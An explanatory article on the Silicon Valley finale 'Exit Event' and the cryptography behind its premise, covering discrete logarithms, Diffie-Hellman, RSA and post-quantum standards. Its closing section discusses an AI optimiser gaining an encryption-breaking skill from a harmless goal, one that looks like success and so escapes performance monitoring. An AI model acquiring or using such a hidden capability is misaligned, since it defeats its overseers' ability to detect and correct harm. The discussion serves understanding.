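# The Silicon Valley finale "Exit Event": failing a launch on purpose to hide a dangerous AI capability

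## The series, its final season and the plot of "Exit Event"

"Exit Event", first shown on HBO on 8 December 2019, is the last episode of *Silicon Valley*, an American television comedy about a technology start-up. Days before a launch expected to make them rich, the start-up's founders discover that their self-improving computer network has learned to break encryption, the scrambling that keeps messages and payments private. They conclude that if they cancel the launch, somebody else will rebuild the network. So they deliberately make the launch fail in public and accept a reputation for extreme incompetence. Cryptographers and AI companies face the same problem of what to do with a dangerous capability that nobody else has yet, and whether hiding it can work.

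### The series and its people

Mike Judge, John Altschuler and Dave Krinsky created *Silicon Valley*, which ran for 53 episodes over six seasons from April 2014. Judge worked as a programmer for a Silicon Valley company in 1987 and left after less than three months. Alec Berg, who ran the show with him, wrote and directed the finale.

Richard Hendricks, a programmer at a large company called Hooli, writes an app for music copyright in his spare time. The app contains a compression algorithm, which packs data into less space, that outperforms everything else in the industry. Richard founds a company, Pied Piper, to build on the algorithm, but its successes don't last. In the first season, Pied Piper wins a start-up contest, but Hooli promptly sues and the investors withdraw. In the third, engineers admire the product but ordinary users abandon it, and a funding deal collapses when Richard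 admits that the usage figures are fake. Paste's *The Silicon Valley Series Finale Fittingly Rewards Failure as Success* describes the formula as a triumph, then unforeseen consequences, then a last-second rescue that sets off the next round. The writers tried to plot a few episodes in which things simply went well, but Berg told Fortune that these were much less fun to write (Hunt, 2019, *Powering Down*).

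Five other people matter to the finale. Bertram Gilfoyle, the network engineer, is a deadpan Satanist who has long worried about AI. TheWrap's *'Silicon Valley' Fact Check* recounts that in an earlier season he agrees to work with an AI company only because a future AI ruler might punish those who had not helped it to power, and that he asks Richard for an email confirming that he helped. Dinesh Chugtai, a programmer and Gilfoyle's permanent rival, is the most open about wanting the money. Jared Dunn, the chief operating officer, left Hooli to work for Richard and is excessively devoted to him. Monica Hall worked for the venture capital firm that first backed the company, left to co-found her own firm, and then joined Pied Piper as chief financial officer. Gabe is an employee who doesn't know about the founders' plan and nearly foils it by being conscientious.

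### PiperNet and Son of Anton

From the fourth season, Richard works on PiperNet, a decentralised internet. Most data on the ordinary internet sits on servers that companies own. PiperNet spreads it across users' phones, which Richard's compression makes practical. Richard wants to protect privacy, and the final season opens with him promising Congress that Pied Piper will never collect its users' data. PiperNet had a real-life model in MaidSafe, a company that was trying to build a decentralised web. Several MaidSafe staff advised the series.

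Son of Anton is an AI that Gilfoyle wrote. Its name comes from his servers. According to *Silicon Valley Notes and Trivia*, on the fan site Siliconvalleyism, he named them Anton after Anton LaVey, the founder of the Church of Satan. In "RussFest", the episode before the finale, Gilfoyle has the AI order the office lunch, and it fulfills a request for cheap hamburgers by ordering 4,000 pounds of meat.

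The two systems are joined in that same episode, which The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley takes a late series gamble* recounts in detail. AT&T walks away from an agreement with Pied Piper, and Richard hides this from his employees. He has also promised that PiperNet will run everything at the billionaire Russ Hanneman's desert music festival, including payments for food, water and toilets and a giant hologram of Hanneman. The network slows as the crowd joins it, and Richard accuses a competitor, Laurie Bream, of sabotage. She replies that there was no sabotage. She says PiperNet cannot cope with large numbers of users because his algorithm does not scale, and that her own network has the same defect.

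Richard shuts himself away for hours, reverse-engineers Son of Anton and merges it with his compression code, but he has picked up a prototype that Dinesh had altered. The hybrid sends drones swooping at the crowd and turns the hologram monstrous before the power fails. When the team restarts everything, PiperNet runs at 160 percent of its capacity and keeps climbing, and no one on the team fully understands why. AT&T returns, and Pied Piper gets its contract. Summaries give inconsistent figures, with a $100 million contract but also talk of a billion-dollar launch, though the amount doesn't affect the plot.

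At this point, PiperNet contains an optimiser that keeps improving the network without anyone directing the changes. The engineers gave it the goal of moving and storing data more efficiently, but no list of methods to avoid.

### Encryption and keys

The discovery in the finale concerns encryption, which turns a readable message into what looks like a random string. A key, in effect a very long number, turns it back. Modern encryption stays secure even when the method is public, because an outsider without the key would need an impractical amount of computing to recover the message.

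In older encryption schemes, the sender and receiver use the same key, so they first need a safe way to share it. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, solves this problem with a matching pair of keys. The receiver publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other private, since only that key can decrypt it. This lets strangers communicate securely.

Anyone could in principle calculate the secret key from the published one, because the two are mathematically related, but the calculation would take too long to be practical. Phones and web browsers typically use public-key methods to agree on a shared key at the start of a conversation, then use that key to encrypt the conversation. Closely related methods produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that a software update comes from its maker. Both uses are secure only as long as certain calculations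 remain slow.

A network that carries an encrypted message handles only the scrambled version. It can deliver the message but should not be able to distinguish the letters in it from the full stops.

### What happens in the finale

The most complete published account of the plot is The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home*. PiperNet is days away from reaching hundreds of millions of AT&T customers. To mark the occasion, Monica gives Richard a framed enlargement of his text message telling her the deal was done. It shows three full stops, although Richard had typed four as a joke. Show Snob (2020) gives the same counts.

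Messages between the two phones were encrypted, so nothing in between should have been able to detect a full stop, let alone remove it as superfluous. Richard spends the night working through calculations, and in the morning he tells the others that PiperNet, in its search for better compression, has found a way around the encryption of text messages and will keep learning until it can get past all encryption. MEAWW's *'Silicon Valley' Season 6 finale sees folkloric ending* adds Gilfoyle's explanation that the compression and the AI have been improving each other. When Jared asks whether the news is good or bad, Gilfoyle recommends "abject terror".

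According to *Silicon Valley Ethics* (2020), a post on Computational Complexity, a computer scientist's blog, the dialogue specifies that the AI has found a fast, general solution to the discrete logarithm, a mathematical problem whose difficulty protects much public-key encryption. Reviewers described the breakthrough more loosely, as a way past "basic" encryption or all encryption.

The founders now hold a dual-use discovery, one that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Here the benefit and the harm come from the same ability. The network is so efficient partly because it can get past encryption, and launching it would reveal that ability. One of the group objects to giving it up and lists what PiperNet could do: bring the internet to poor communities and refugees, help students who cannot get online at home, and speed up genomic research and perhaps the search for a cure for cancer.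 Gilfoyle argues for destroying it. If they cancel the launch or shut the network down, others will try to copy or reverse-engineer it, so the launch, in the line that Computational Complexity quotes, "has to fail, publicly and spectacularly". Richard curses and resists, but then agrees.

Dinesh agrees that the company has to fail and asks the others to keep him away from the attempt. He tells them that he is greedy and unreliable, and that he will sabotage the plan if given any chance. He asks them to revoke his access to the company's systems and ignore whatever he says later, even if he begs. Jared calls this the most courageous act of cowardice he has ever seen.

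The launch takes place at Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. Gilfoyle has replaced the working code with a faulty version. At headquarters, Gabe and John, an engineer from the data centre, notice the fault and restore the original, meaning to help. Dinesh learns of this from Gabe, who hands him a thumb drive with the faulty code on it. The others have resolved not to believe Dinesh, but he persuades them that the working code has been restored. He runs up the stairs of the tower, gets his access back from Gilfoyle at the last minute and uploads the faulty code.

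Accounts differ on what the code was meant to do. According to one, it would disrupt satellite signals across a wide area, while The A.V. Club mentions only an attempt to jam signals, without naming a kind. In both, the jamming produces a high-pitched tone that rats can hear but people and dogs cannot. Rats pour into the streets of one city after another, echoing the legend of the Pied Piper of Hamelin, after whom the company is named. The company's share price collapses, late-night comedians make fun of it, and Richard closes it for good. That evening the founders drink tequila and watch workmen take down their billboard.

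Scenes from a documentary made ten years later interrupt and then conclude the story. Its makers believe the failure was genuine. Richard has become a professor of ethics in technology at Stanford. Gilfoyle and Dinesh run a prosperous cybersecurity firm, Monica works for a Washington think tank that is probably the National Security Agency, and Jared looks after the residents of a nursing home. The A.V. Club points out that Bill Gates, playing himself, is the only interviewee who suspects the official version leaves something out. HBO released a longer cut of the documentary separately.

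The friends revisit the house where the company started. The student who lives there has never heard of Pied Piper and wonders whether it was some kind of social media company. In the last scene, Richard offers to show the film crew the only surviving copy of the original code, which he keeps on a thumb drive. He expects to find it in his office desk, according to Gallaga in *Uncanny Valley*, but it is not there. The credits roll while he searches.

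### How the writers arrived at this ending

For most of the show's run, its makers had a different ending in mind. Berg told Hunt that they had long thought of the series, "in pretentious terms", as the story of a man who invented fire and had to decide what to do with it. He could protect it or sell it, and he might be responsible if somebody else did harm with it. The writers decided that Richard should not profit. He would make the algorithm open source, publishing the code for anyone to use, because it would do more good that way. They played with this idea for several years.

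Judge and Berg give slightly different accounts of how the ending developed. Judge told The Hollywood Reporter, in remarks that Collider reprinted, that the open-source ending dated from the second or third season. He said the broadcast ending came only while they were writing the sixth season, when the technical consultants described a theoretical "end of encryption". Berg says in Entertainment Weekly's *Silicon Valley boss on cliffhanger series finale, who popped up* that the original plan dated back only about two seasons and that the finished ending is a slightly modified version of it.

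Both descriptions fit Richard, since he sacrifices the company either way. But his plan for the technology reverses completely because of a single fact about what it can do. He first intends to do good by giving his invention to everybody, and then by making sure that nobody gets it.

It is less clear what the consultants described. In Hunt's text, Judge says that the ending fell into place once the writers heard about AI powerful enough to break encryption, but the words about AI are a paraphrase in editorial brackets. Judge's remarks to The Hollywood Reporter do not mention AI. A theoretical end of encryption would fit quantum computers at least as well, and the writers may have combined that prospect with the AI already in the story.

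Jonathan Dotan led the consultants. TV Insider's *‘Silicon Valley’ Series Finale* quotes Berg calling him the head technical advisor. The consultants read scripts and watched rough cuts. When Judge trimmed a scene in "RussFest" in which Richard rages about what he has done with Gilfoyle's AI, Dotan wrote to insist that he put back an obscene remark about gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Long before that, Stanford professor Tsachy Weissman and graduate student Vinith Misra had devised a measure of compression performance at the producers' request.

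The idea for the rats came from another consultant, Todd Silverstein. The writers were asking him how the launch might fail, and had already come up with phones making a strange noise. Silverstein told them that a downstairs neighbour at his old apartment had installed a sonic pest repellent, which drove rats and insects up into his rooms. Sarah Walker, one of the writers, saw the connection with the company's name. Viewers assumed the writers had been saving the joke for six years.

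Berg told Hunt that the theme is that inventing things may not always be good for us. The script originally made this explicit with a story about the QWERTY keyboard, but that part was cut. According to the story, which is popular but disputed by historians, the keyboard's designers arranged the letters awkwardly so that fast typists would not jam the machine. It would have given the finale a second example of engineers making a product worse on purpose.

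The documentary was a late addition. Berg told Entertainment Weekly that once the writers knew the characters would pretend to fail, they had a public story and a private one, and a film-maker who knew only the public story would let them show both. The missing thumb drive began as a joke about a possible follow-up. Berg had no plans to make a sequel, but he liked the idea that the group builds a "doomsday device" and Richard then forgets where he put it.

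## What a fast solution to the discrete logarithm would break

The show defines PiperNet's discovery in one line of dialogue. As Computational Complexity quotes it, the AI "developed a general solution to discrete log in polynomial time". Such a solution would break nearly all the public-key encryption in use in December 2019. It would leave several other kinds of encryption intact, so this line alone doesn't support the characters' belief that all encryption is finished.

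### The discrete logarithm

A logarithm undoes a power. Since 10^3 is 1,000, the logarithm of 1,000 to base 10 is 3. The discrete logarithm does the same in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by a prime number p. With p = 23, 5^2 is 25, which leaves 2, and 5^3 is 125, which leaves 10. Mathematicians write the second result as 5^3 = 10 mod 23. Solving a discrete logarithm means finding the exponent x for which g^x = y mod p, given the prime p, the base g and the remainder y.

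Ordinary logarithms are easy to find by repeated guessing because the powers of 10 keep growing, so if a guess gives too small a number, the exponent must be higher. Remainders go up and down as the exponent grows, so a remainder close to the right one doesn't mean that the exponent is close. For example, the first eight powers of 5 mod 23 are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8, 17 and 16.

The forward calculation is quick even with enormous numbers. In *On Factoring Integers and Evaluating Discrete Logarithms*, Gregg (2003) describes the usual shortcut, which is to square the base repeatedly to get g^2, g^4, g^8 and so on, then multiply together the powers whose exponents add up to the required one. An exponent 2,048 binary digits (bits) long takes about 4,000 multiplications at most. LaMacchia and Odlyzko write in *Computation of Discrete Logarithms in Prime Fields* that the reverse "appears to be quite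 hard in general". Many of the most widely used public-key systems depend on that difficulty, but nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

### Agreeing on a key in public

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to use this imbalance to create a shared secret. Suppose Richard's and Monica's phones use it with the tiny numbers p = 23 and g = 5, which can be public.

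1. Richard's phone picks the secret exponent 6 and sends 5^6 mod 23, which is 8.
2. Monica's phone picks the secret exponent 15 and sends 5^15 mod 23, which is 19.
3. Richard's phone raises the 19 it received to the power 6. The result, mod 23, is 2.
4. Monica's phone raises the 8 it received to the power 15. The result, mod 23, is also 2.

The results match because both phones calculated 5^(6 × 15), but in different orders. They can now use 2 as the key for an ordinary cipher, although neither phone sent it.

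An eavesdropper between the phones sees 23, 5, 8 and 19. Multiplying 8 by 19 mod 23 doesn't help, because it gives 14, which is 5^(6 + 15) and not 5^(6 × 15). But finding either of the two secret exponents is enough to compute the shared secret. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper can solve 5^x = 8 mod 23 by trial and error, which gives x = 6. The eavesdropper then calculates 19^6 mod 23, as Richard's phone did, and gets the shared secret, 2.

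This attack obtains the key and decrypts the message in the normal way, without breaking the cipher itself. That would fit the clue in the episode, because a network with the key could also delete a full stop and encrypt the shortened text again.

### Why ordinary methods fail on real keys

Real systems use primes of at least 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, so trying every exponent would take around 10^616 attempts. The same small example can show how two of the faster methods work.

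The first method, baby-step giant-step, uses the fact that every exponent below 25 equals 5j + i for some i and j between 0 and 4. The attacker lists 5^0 to 5^4, which are 1, 5, 2, 10 and 4 mod 23, and then repeatedly divides the target by 5^5 until the result is in the list. Dividing 8 by 5^5, which in this arithmetic means multiplying by 15, gives 5. Since 5 is in the list as 5^1 and was reached after one division, the exponent is 5 + 1 = 6. The number of steps grows with the square root of p, which still has about 308 digits for a 2,048-bit prime. Stanford's *Factoring and Discrete Logarithms* lists this and related square-root methods as the best known for groups in general, a group being any set with a suitable rule for combining its members.

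The second method, index calculus, relies on the fact that whole numbers split into primes. Since 5^2 = 2 mod 23, the discrete logarithm of 2 is 2. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, its logarithm is 2 + 2 + 2, or 6. With a large prime, the attacker collects many relations between small primes and solves them as a system of equations to get the logarithm of each small prime. The attacker then multiplies the target by powers of g until the product also splits into small primes.

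The number field sieve is the most refined version. Gregg reports its running time for discrete logarithms as roughly e raised to the power 3^(2/3) × (ln p)^(1/3) × (ln ln p)^(2/3), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 2,048-bit prime this comes to about 10^38 steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second more than three trillion years. Later versions are around a thousand times faster but would still need billions of years. Designers of encryption rely on the attacker's work growing much faster than the users' work as the prime gets longer. By the same formula, doubling the prime's length multiplies the attacker's work by about 10^13, while the two phones' work grows only about eightfold.

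### What polynomial time promises

A polynomial-time method would close the gap. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of bits in the input. If a method took n^3 steps, a 2,048-bit problem would need about nine billion, which a laptop could do in a few seconds. Doubling the key length would multiply the attacker's work by eight, but it would multiply the users' work by about as much, so longer keys would no longer protect anybody.

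But the fixed power can be large. A method that took n^12 steps would also run in polynomial time, and for a 2,048-bit key it would need about 5 × 10^39 steps, more than the number field sieve needs. Jameson Lopp, chief security officer at the bitcoin company Casa, says in CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* that a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to run.

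What counts as a step also matters. Shamir (1977), in *Factoring Numbers in O(log n) Arithmetic Steps*, proved that a factor of an integer can be found in a number of arithmetic steps proportional to the integer's length. This didn't threaten encryption, because the numbers in the calculation grow so large that a computer would need exponentially many bit operations to handle them.

The text message establishes that PiperNet is dangerous, which the line of dialogue alone does not. The network got past the message's encryption in ordinary use, so the method is fast enough in practice, whatever its exponent.

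### Why "general" matters

A method that worked only for prime p would break the exchange between the two phones. As far as anyone knows, it would not break RSA, the other classic public-key system. An RSA user multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product N. Anyone who can factor N can calculate the private key, and Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* puts the time needed to factor a 2,048-bit N at many trillions of years.

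A fast solution would break RSA if it also works when the modulus, the number we divide by, is composite (a product of smaller numbers). Eric Bach proved this in 1984, extending work Gary Miller published in 1976. Bach's reduction, a method for turning a solver for one problem into a solver for another, is easy to follow with N = 15.

The powers of 2 mod 15 are 2, 4, 8, 1, and then they repeat. The fourth power is the first to equal 1, so 2 has order 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 2^2 is 4. Squaring 4 gives 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so 15 divides 4^2 − 1. That number equals (4 − 1) × (4 + 1), and 15 divides neither bracket on its own, so each bracket must share a factor with 15. The greatest common divisor of 3 and 15 is 3, and that of 5 and 15 is 5, which gives the two prime factors of 15.

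When N has 617 digits, nobody can list the powers of 2 until one leaves 1, so the discrete-logarithm solver is needed. Bach first raises 2 to a small prime power, because a solver asked which power of 2 leaves 1 could correctly answer 0. With N = 15, for example, 2^3 is 8, and the solver looks for the power of 8 that leaves 2. The answer is 3, since 8^3 is 512, which leaves 2 mod 15. So 2^9 leaves 2, and therefore 2^8 leaves 1. The exponent 8 is a multiple of the order, and halving it repeatedly leads back to 2^2 = 4 and the same factors.

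Some starting numbers fail. For example, 14 has order 2, and raising it to half that power gives 14, which is −1 mod 15 and doesn't help factor 15. But Gregg shows in his expanded version of the proof that at least half of all starting numbers succeed, so the chance that twenty random attempts all fail is below one in a million.

Nobody has shown the reverse, that fast factoring would also solve discrete logarithms. Gregg calls it a common misconception that fast factoring would break all encryption based on number theory. But he expects fast solutions to both problems at about the same time, because the best methods for each use the same ideas and run at the same speed. In *A Key Distribution System Equivalent to Factoring*, McCurley designed a variant of Diffie-Hellman to guard against this uncertainty. It stays secure if an attacker can quickly factor or quickly solve discrete logarithms,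 but not if the attacker can do both. A discrete logarithm solver that handled composite moduli could do both, so it would break McCurley's scheme as well.

Many newer systems are protected by elliptic curves, which use points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The secret is a number x, and the public key is a starting point added to itself x times. Recovering x is again a discrete logarithm, but points don't split into small primes, so index calculus doesn't work on the curves in common use. Attackers have to use square-root methods, which is why 256-bit elliptic-curve keys are considered safe when other systems need 2,048 bits or more.

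A fast method for remainders would not automatically work for points on curves, though the most natural reading of "general" includes both. Mathematicians have proved that when a group's size is prime, any ordinary method that uses only the group's rule for combining its members, and not what those members are, needs about as many steps as the square-root methods. To be fast in both cases, the AI's method would have to exploit something specific about numbers and about points on curves.

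Quantum computers are the best comparison. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm with which a large quantum computer could factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms. "We have had these two foundations for encryption over several decades", the cryptographer Chris Peikert told Metz, referring to factoring and elliptic curves, and he added that a quantum computer could break both. Cryptographers fear such a machine, but it does not exist yet. If "general" is read broadly, PiperNet can break the same encryption using ordinary phones.

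### Why this does not prove that P = NP

Lance Fortnow, who wrote the Computational Complexity post, compares the founders to people who email him claiming to have proved that P = NP and asking whether they should keep the algorithm secret. He calls their choice a "P v NP dilemma". A reader objected in the comments that "DLOG isn't NP complete". The objection is essentially right, and the distinction greatly affects what the AI could do.

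P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. Whether the two classes are the same is a central open question in computer science, and most researchers believe they are not. The discrete logarithm problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, such as x = 6, by calculating 5^6 mod 23.

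Gregg proves that if P = NP, then discrete logarithms are easy to compute. The proof turns the search into a series of yes-or-no questions. To solve 5^x = 8 mod 23, for example, a computer can check whether there is a solution below 11 (yes), below 6 (no), below 8 (yes) and below 7 (yes), which leaves x = 6. If P = NP, a computer can answer each question quickly, and it needs only about 2,048 questions for a 2,048-bit prime.

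A fast solution to the discrete logarithm would not by itself prove that P = NP. Someone would also have to show that the discrete logarithm is NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP can be converted into it. Nobody has done so, and few expect it. Strictly speaking, the reader overstated the case, since a proof that it is *not* NP-complete would also prove that P and NP differ.

A practical method for solving every problem in NP would be far more destructive than PiperNet. It would find the keys to almost any cipher, because a correct key is easy to recognise by the readable message it produces. CryptoPotato reports that Adam Back, the inventor of Hashcash, told his followers that elliptic curves and the hash function SHA-256 are unlikely to suffer whichever way the P versus NP question is resolved. If P = NP is proved, he can be right only if the resulting algorithm is too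 slow to use. Fortnow notes that some encryption, such as one-time pads, would survive even a practical algorithm.

### What survives

The table compares a solver that handles only prime moduli with one that also handles composite moduli and elliptic curves. "Safe" means that the solver is not known to help an attacker.

| System | Use | Prime moduli only | Fully general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie-Hellman with a prime modulus | Agreeing on keys | Broken | Broken |
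| RSA | Encryption and signatures | Safe | Broken |
| Elliptic-curve systems | Agreeing on keys, signatures | Safe | Broken |
| AES, with a key shared by other means | Encrypting data | Safe | Safe |
| Hash functions such as SHA-256 | Checking that data is unaltered | Safe | Safe |
| One-time pads | Encrypting data | Safe | Safe |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Agreeing on keys (ML-KEM), signatures (ML-DSA) | Safe | Safe |

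AES, the standard symmetric cipher, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It substitutes and mixes the bits of a message over several rounds and does not rely on discrete logarithms. But the solver would break the public-key methods that normally supply AES keys, so AES would protect only people who had shared a key another way, such as in person or by courier. Mobile operators already do something similar when they put a secret key on each SIM card and keep a copy.

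A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a file that matches a given fingerprint. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from hash functions alone. *What's next for encryption if the RSA algorithm is broken?* (Wayner, 2021) mentions one such scheme, SPHINCS+.

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message. The two sides use it once and then destroy it. An intercepted five-letter message could stand for any five-letter word, because each word has a key that would produce that message and all keys are equally likely, so no algorithm can do better than guess. The drawback is that so much key has to be delivered in advance. Fortnow suggests handing out pads on USB drives.

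Of the schemes on the list that would survive, only the post-quantum ones could take over public-key encryption on the open internet. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a contest to find replacements for RSA, and in 2024 it published standards for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both depend on problems about lattices, such as finding the grid point closest to a given location. This is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in several hundred without a convenient description of the grid. The owner of the private key has such a description, while the public sees only an inconvenient one. The designers assumed an attacker with a quantum computer, so they had to avoid the discrete logarithm altogether. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by its AI, on the underlying lattice problems, though ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical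 Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the attack has no practical consequences for today's security.

In Wayner's article, Hellman also proposes that two computers run several different key exchanges and combine the results into a single key, so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

None of this would have helped much if the founders had released their solver when the episode aired, because almost nothing was ready to replace what it would have broken. According to Wayner, NIST had only narrowed the field to 26 candidates in 2019. Even in October 2025, an article on SoylentNews reported that less than half of the secure web connections inside the network of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, were quantum-resistant, and that only 18 percent of Fortune 500 networks supported such connections.

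### Power grids, nuclear codes and the end of privacy

The characters expect a catastrophe. In Gallaga's paraphrase, PiperNet would hack self-driving cars, infiltrate electrical grids and steal nuclear codes. Morrow, in *'Silicon Valley' cracks its last jokes*, adds banks to the list. Rowles (2019), in *'Silicon Valley' Is Over. This Is How It Ended*, quotes a prediction from the scene that "pure violence will become the only basis of power".

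There is a good case that cars, banks and grids would be at risk, mainly because attackers could forge signatures. In signature schemes based on the discrete logarithm, a manufacturer publishes g^x and signs its software with the secret x. The calculation that recovered 6 from 8 would recover x. An attacker could then sign a malicious update, and a car or a piece of grid equipment that checked the signature would accept it as genuine. The attacker would still need a way to reach the equipment, so machines with no outside connection would be much safer.

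Websites have the same weakness. A browser trusts a bank's site because a certificate authority has signed a statement that the site's public key belongs to the bank. Wayner found that several major authorities, including Amazon and GoDaddy, relied on RSA for their root certificates, which are used to verify all the others. Someone who had a root key could impersonate any site. Wayner points out that repairs would be slow because browser makers would have to ship new versions and new algorithms take years to test and deploy. He doesn't mention that the repair would normally arrive as a signed update, and the attacker could forge that signature too.

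The prediction about nuclear codes is much weaker. Governments keep the details of their launch systems secret, so outsiders don't know how much those systems rely on public-key encryption. But a code printed on a card has no public key to attack, and if a military link used symmetric keys delivered by hand, the solver couldn't break its encryption. PiperNet might expose some military communications, but a solution to the discrete logarithm doesn't support Rowles's summary that anyone who wanted the nuclear codes could have them.

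Privacy would suffer more than the dialogue suggests, because a solver would also expose past conversations. Someone who recorded the exchange between the two phones would have 8 and 19 on file. Many systems delete their secret exponents after each conversation so that a thief who later steals a phone cannot read old messages, but a solver could recalculate the exponent from the recording years later. New software would protect only new messages. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies must switch their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030, and to post-quantum signatures a year later. Replacing key agreement first makes sense because an eavesdropper can store today's traffic and decrypt it later, whereas a forger needs the solver while people still trust the old signatures.

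The prediction that the network will go on to defeat *all* encryption is a separate claim. A discrete-logarithm solver would not help it break AES or lattice-based encryption, so it would need further, largely unrelated discoveries. Metz does report that if an AI cracked RSA, other techniques might be in danger too, which is a reasonable ground for worry about what the same system might find next. But PiperNet could not break a one-time pad however much it learned, because an intercepted message would contain no information about its contents except their length.

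## Could a network optimiser learn to break encryption?

Nobody asks PiperNet to break encryption. According to The A.V. Club, the network became so good at compression that it began compressing text messages, and their encryption was an obstacle. The story is right that encrypted data resists compression and that an optimiser would gain a lot by overcoming this, but it is much harder to see how a compression program could learn to do it. AI models have found new attacks on encryption since July 2026, but researchers had told them to look for such attacks.

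### Why ciphertext doesn't shrink

A program can compress ordinary text because people use some letters and words far more often than others. It gives common patterns short codes and rare patterns long ones, so most messages come out shorter. But it can't shorten every possible input. A lossless compressor has to turn different inputs into different outputs so that the receiver can rebuild the original exactly. There are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight can't get shorter.

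The same count works for longer strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To save at least 10 bits, a compressor must output a string of n − 10 bits or fewer, and only 2^(n−9) − 1 such strings exist. That is just under 1/2^9 of the total, so a compressor can shorten fewer than 1 in 512 strings by 10 bits or more. For a saving of 20 bits, the limit is about 1 in 524,000. These limits apply to every lossless compressor, including any that an AI might invent.

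Ciphertext, the encrypted form of a message, ought to look like a random string. Cryptographers make this exact by imagining a test D, which can be any efficient procedure that takes a string and answers 1 for "ciphertext" or 0 for "random". A cipher is secure in this sense if, for every such D, the following difference is too small for anyone to exploit:

|Pr[D(ciphertext) = 1] − Pr[D(random string) = 1]|

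The minimum requirement in textbooks is slightly weaker. An attacker who chooses two messages of equal length must be unable to tell from the ciphertext which one was encrypted. But the standard ways of using AES are designed to have the stronger property.

A compressor can serve as the test D. Suppose PiperNet could shorten half of all ciphertexts by 10 bits or more. To tell whether a string was ciphertext or random, an attacker would run it through PiperNet and answer "ciphertext" if it shrank by at least 10 bits. The attacker would give that answer for half of the ciphertexts but for fewer than 1 in 512 random strings, a difference of nearly 0.5. With a secure cipher, the difference would be close to zero. So a compressor that saves space on ciphertext exploits a weakness, either in the cipher or in the way somebody used it.

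A real network could still save some space on encrypted traffic without breaking the encryption. Email, for example, carries encrypted attachments in an alphabet of 64 printable characters. Each character takes up eight bits but carries only six bits of data, so a compressor can save a quarter of the space by repacking them. An engineer who saw encrypted traffic shrink would have to rule out this kind of saving before concluding that the encryption had been broken.

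### What an optimiser would gain

The counting argument covers all strings, and the ciphertexts of ordinary messages are a tiny minority of them. Suppose a user encrypts a text of a million bytes with a 32-byte key, and the text on its own would have compressed to 300,000 bytes. The result is a million bytes that look random. But a network that knew the key could send the compressed text along with the key, a little over 300,000 bytes in all. A machine at the other end could decompress the text, encrypt it again and obtain the identical ciphertext. A short version of the ciphertext therefore exists, but a compressor can't produce it without finding the key. (With a one-time pad, the key is as long as the text, so the saving disappears.)

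PiperNet could gain even more on storage. If a thousand people keep encrypted copies of the same film, each under a different key, the files look unrelated and the network has to store them all. With the keys, it could store the film once.

This makes the clue in the episode rather odd. The method above reproduces the ciphertext exactly, so Monica's phone would have displayed all four full stops. Richard discovers that his network can break encryption only because it dropped one from the message. PiperNet must therefore have used lossy compression, which discards minor details, as JPEG does with photographs.

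### From detecting a pattern to deleting a full stop

Detecting a pattern in ciphertext is much easier than reading the message. In RC4, a cipher that websites once used widely, the second byte of the random-looking stream is zero about twice as often as it should be. This bias is enough for RC4 to fail the test for randomness, but an eavesdropper learns almost nothing from it about a single message. A compressor could use it to save less than a hundredth of a bit per message on average. A compressor that beat the counting limit only slightly would therefore still be far from able to recover what Richard had typed.

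Altering an encrypted message is even harder than reading it. Modern messaging systems use authenticated encryption, in which the sender's phone calculates a short tag from the ciphertext and a secret key. The receiving phone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. With a 128-bit tag, a forger's guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts. If PiperNet had removed a full stop without knowing the key, Monica would have seen an error or no message at all.

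The shortened message could pass unnoticed only if PiperNet had the secret key and calculated a new tag for it. A fast solution to the discrete logarithm would provide the key, so the clue fits the line of dialogue better than the idea that a compressor found some regularity in ciphertext.

The episode leaves out a simpler explanation. PiperNet runs on users' phones, where a message sits in readable form before the phone encrypts it. An optimiser with access to that part of the phone could delete a full stop without breaking the encryption. Similarly, a commentator in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says that real attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself and instead target the implementation, meaning the software that carries it out. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026),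 the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption, before it found any flaws in the algorithms.

### A harmful skill from a harmless goal

An optimiser tries changes and keeps those that improve a score. PiperNet's score depends on how little data it has to move, and much of the traffic on a modern network is encrypted, so a way past encryption would improve the score enormously. The engineers could let this happen without intending any harm if they left out a rule against it, and they had no reason to write a rule against something they thought impossible.

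Son of Anton ordered 4,000 pounds of meat because of the same kind of omission, since the request for cheap hamburgers had no upper limit. That mistake was obvious. When PiperNet gets past encryption, however, the engineers see a network running at 160 percent of capacity, which looks like success. It is hard to detect a harmful skill by monitoring performance if the skill improves performance.

An optimiser would have difficulty learning to break encryption because gradient descent and similar methods improve a system through many small steps, each slightly better than the last. Cipher designers deliberately prevent such gradual progress. A 256-bit key with 255 correct bits produces the same sort of gibberish as a random key, so a program that has nearly found the key scores no better than one that has found nothing. The discrete logarithm problem doesn't allow gradual progress either.

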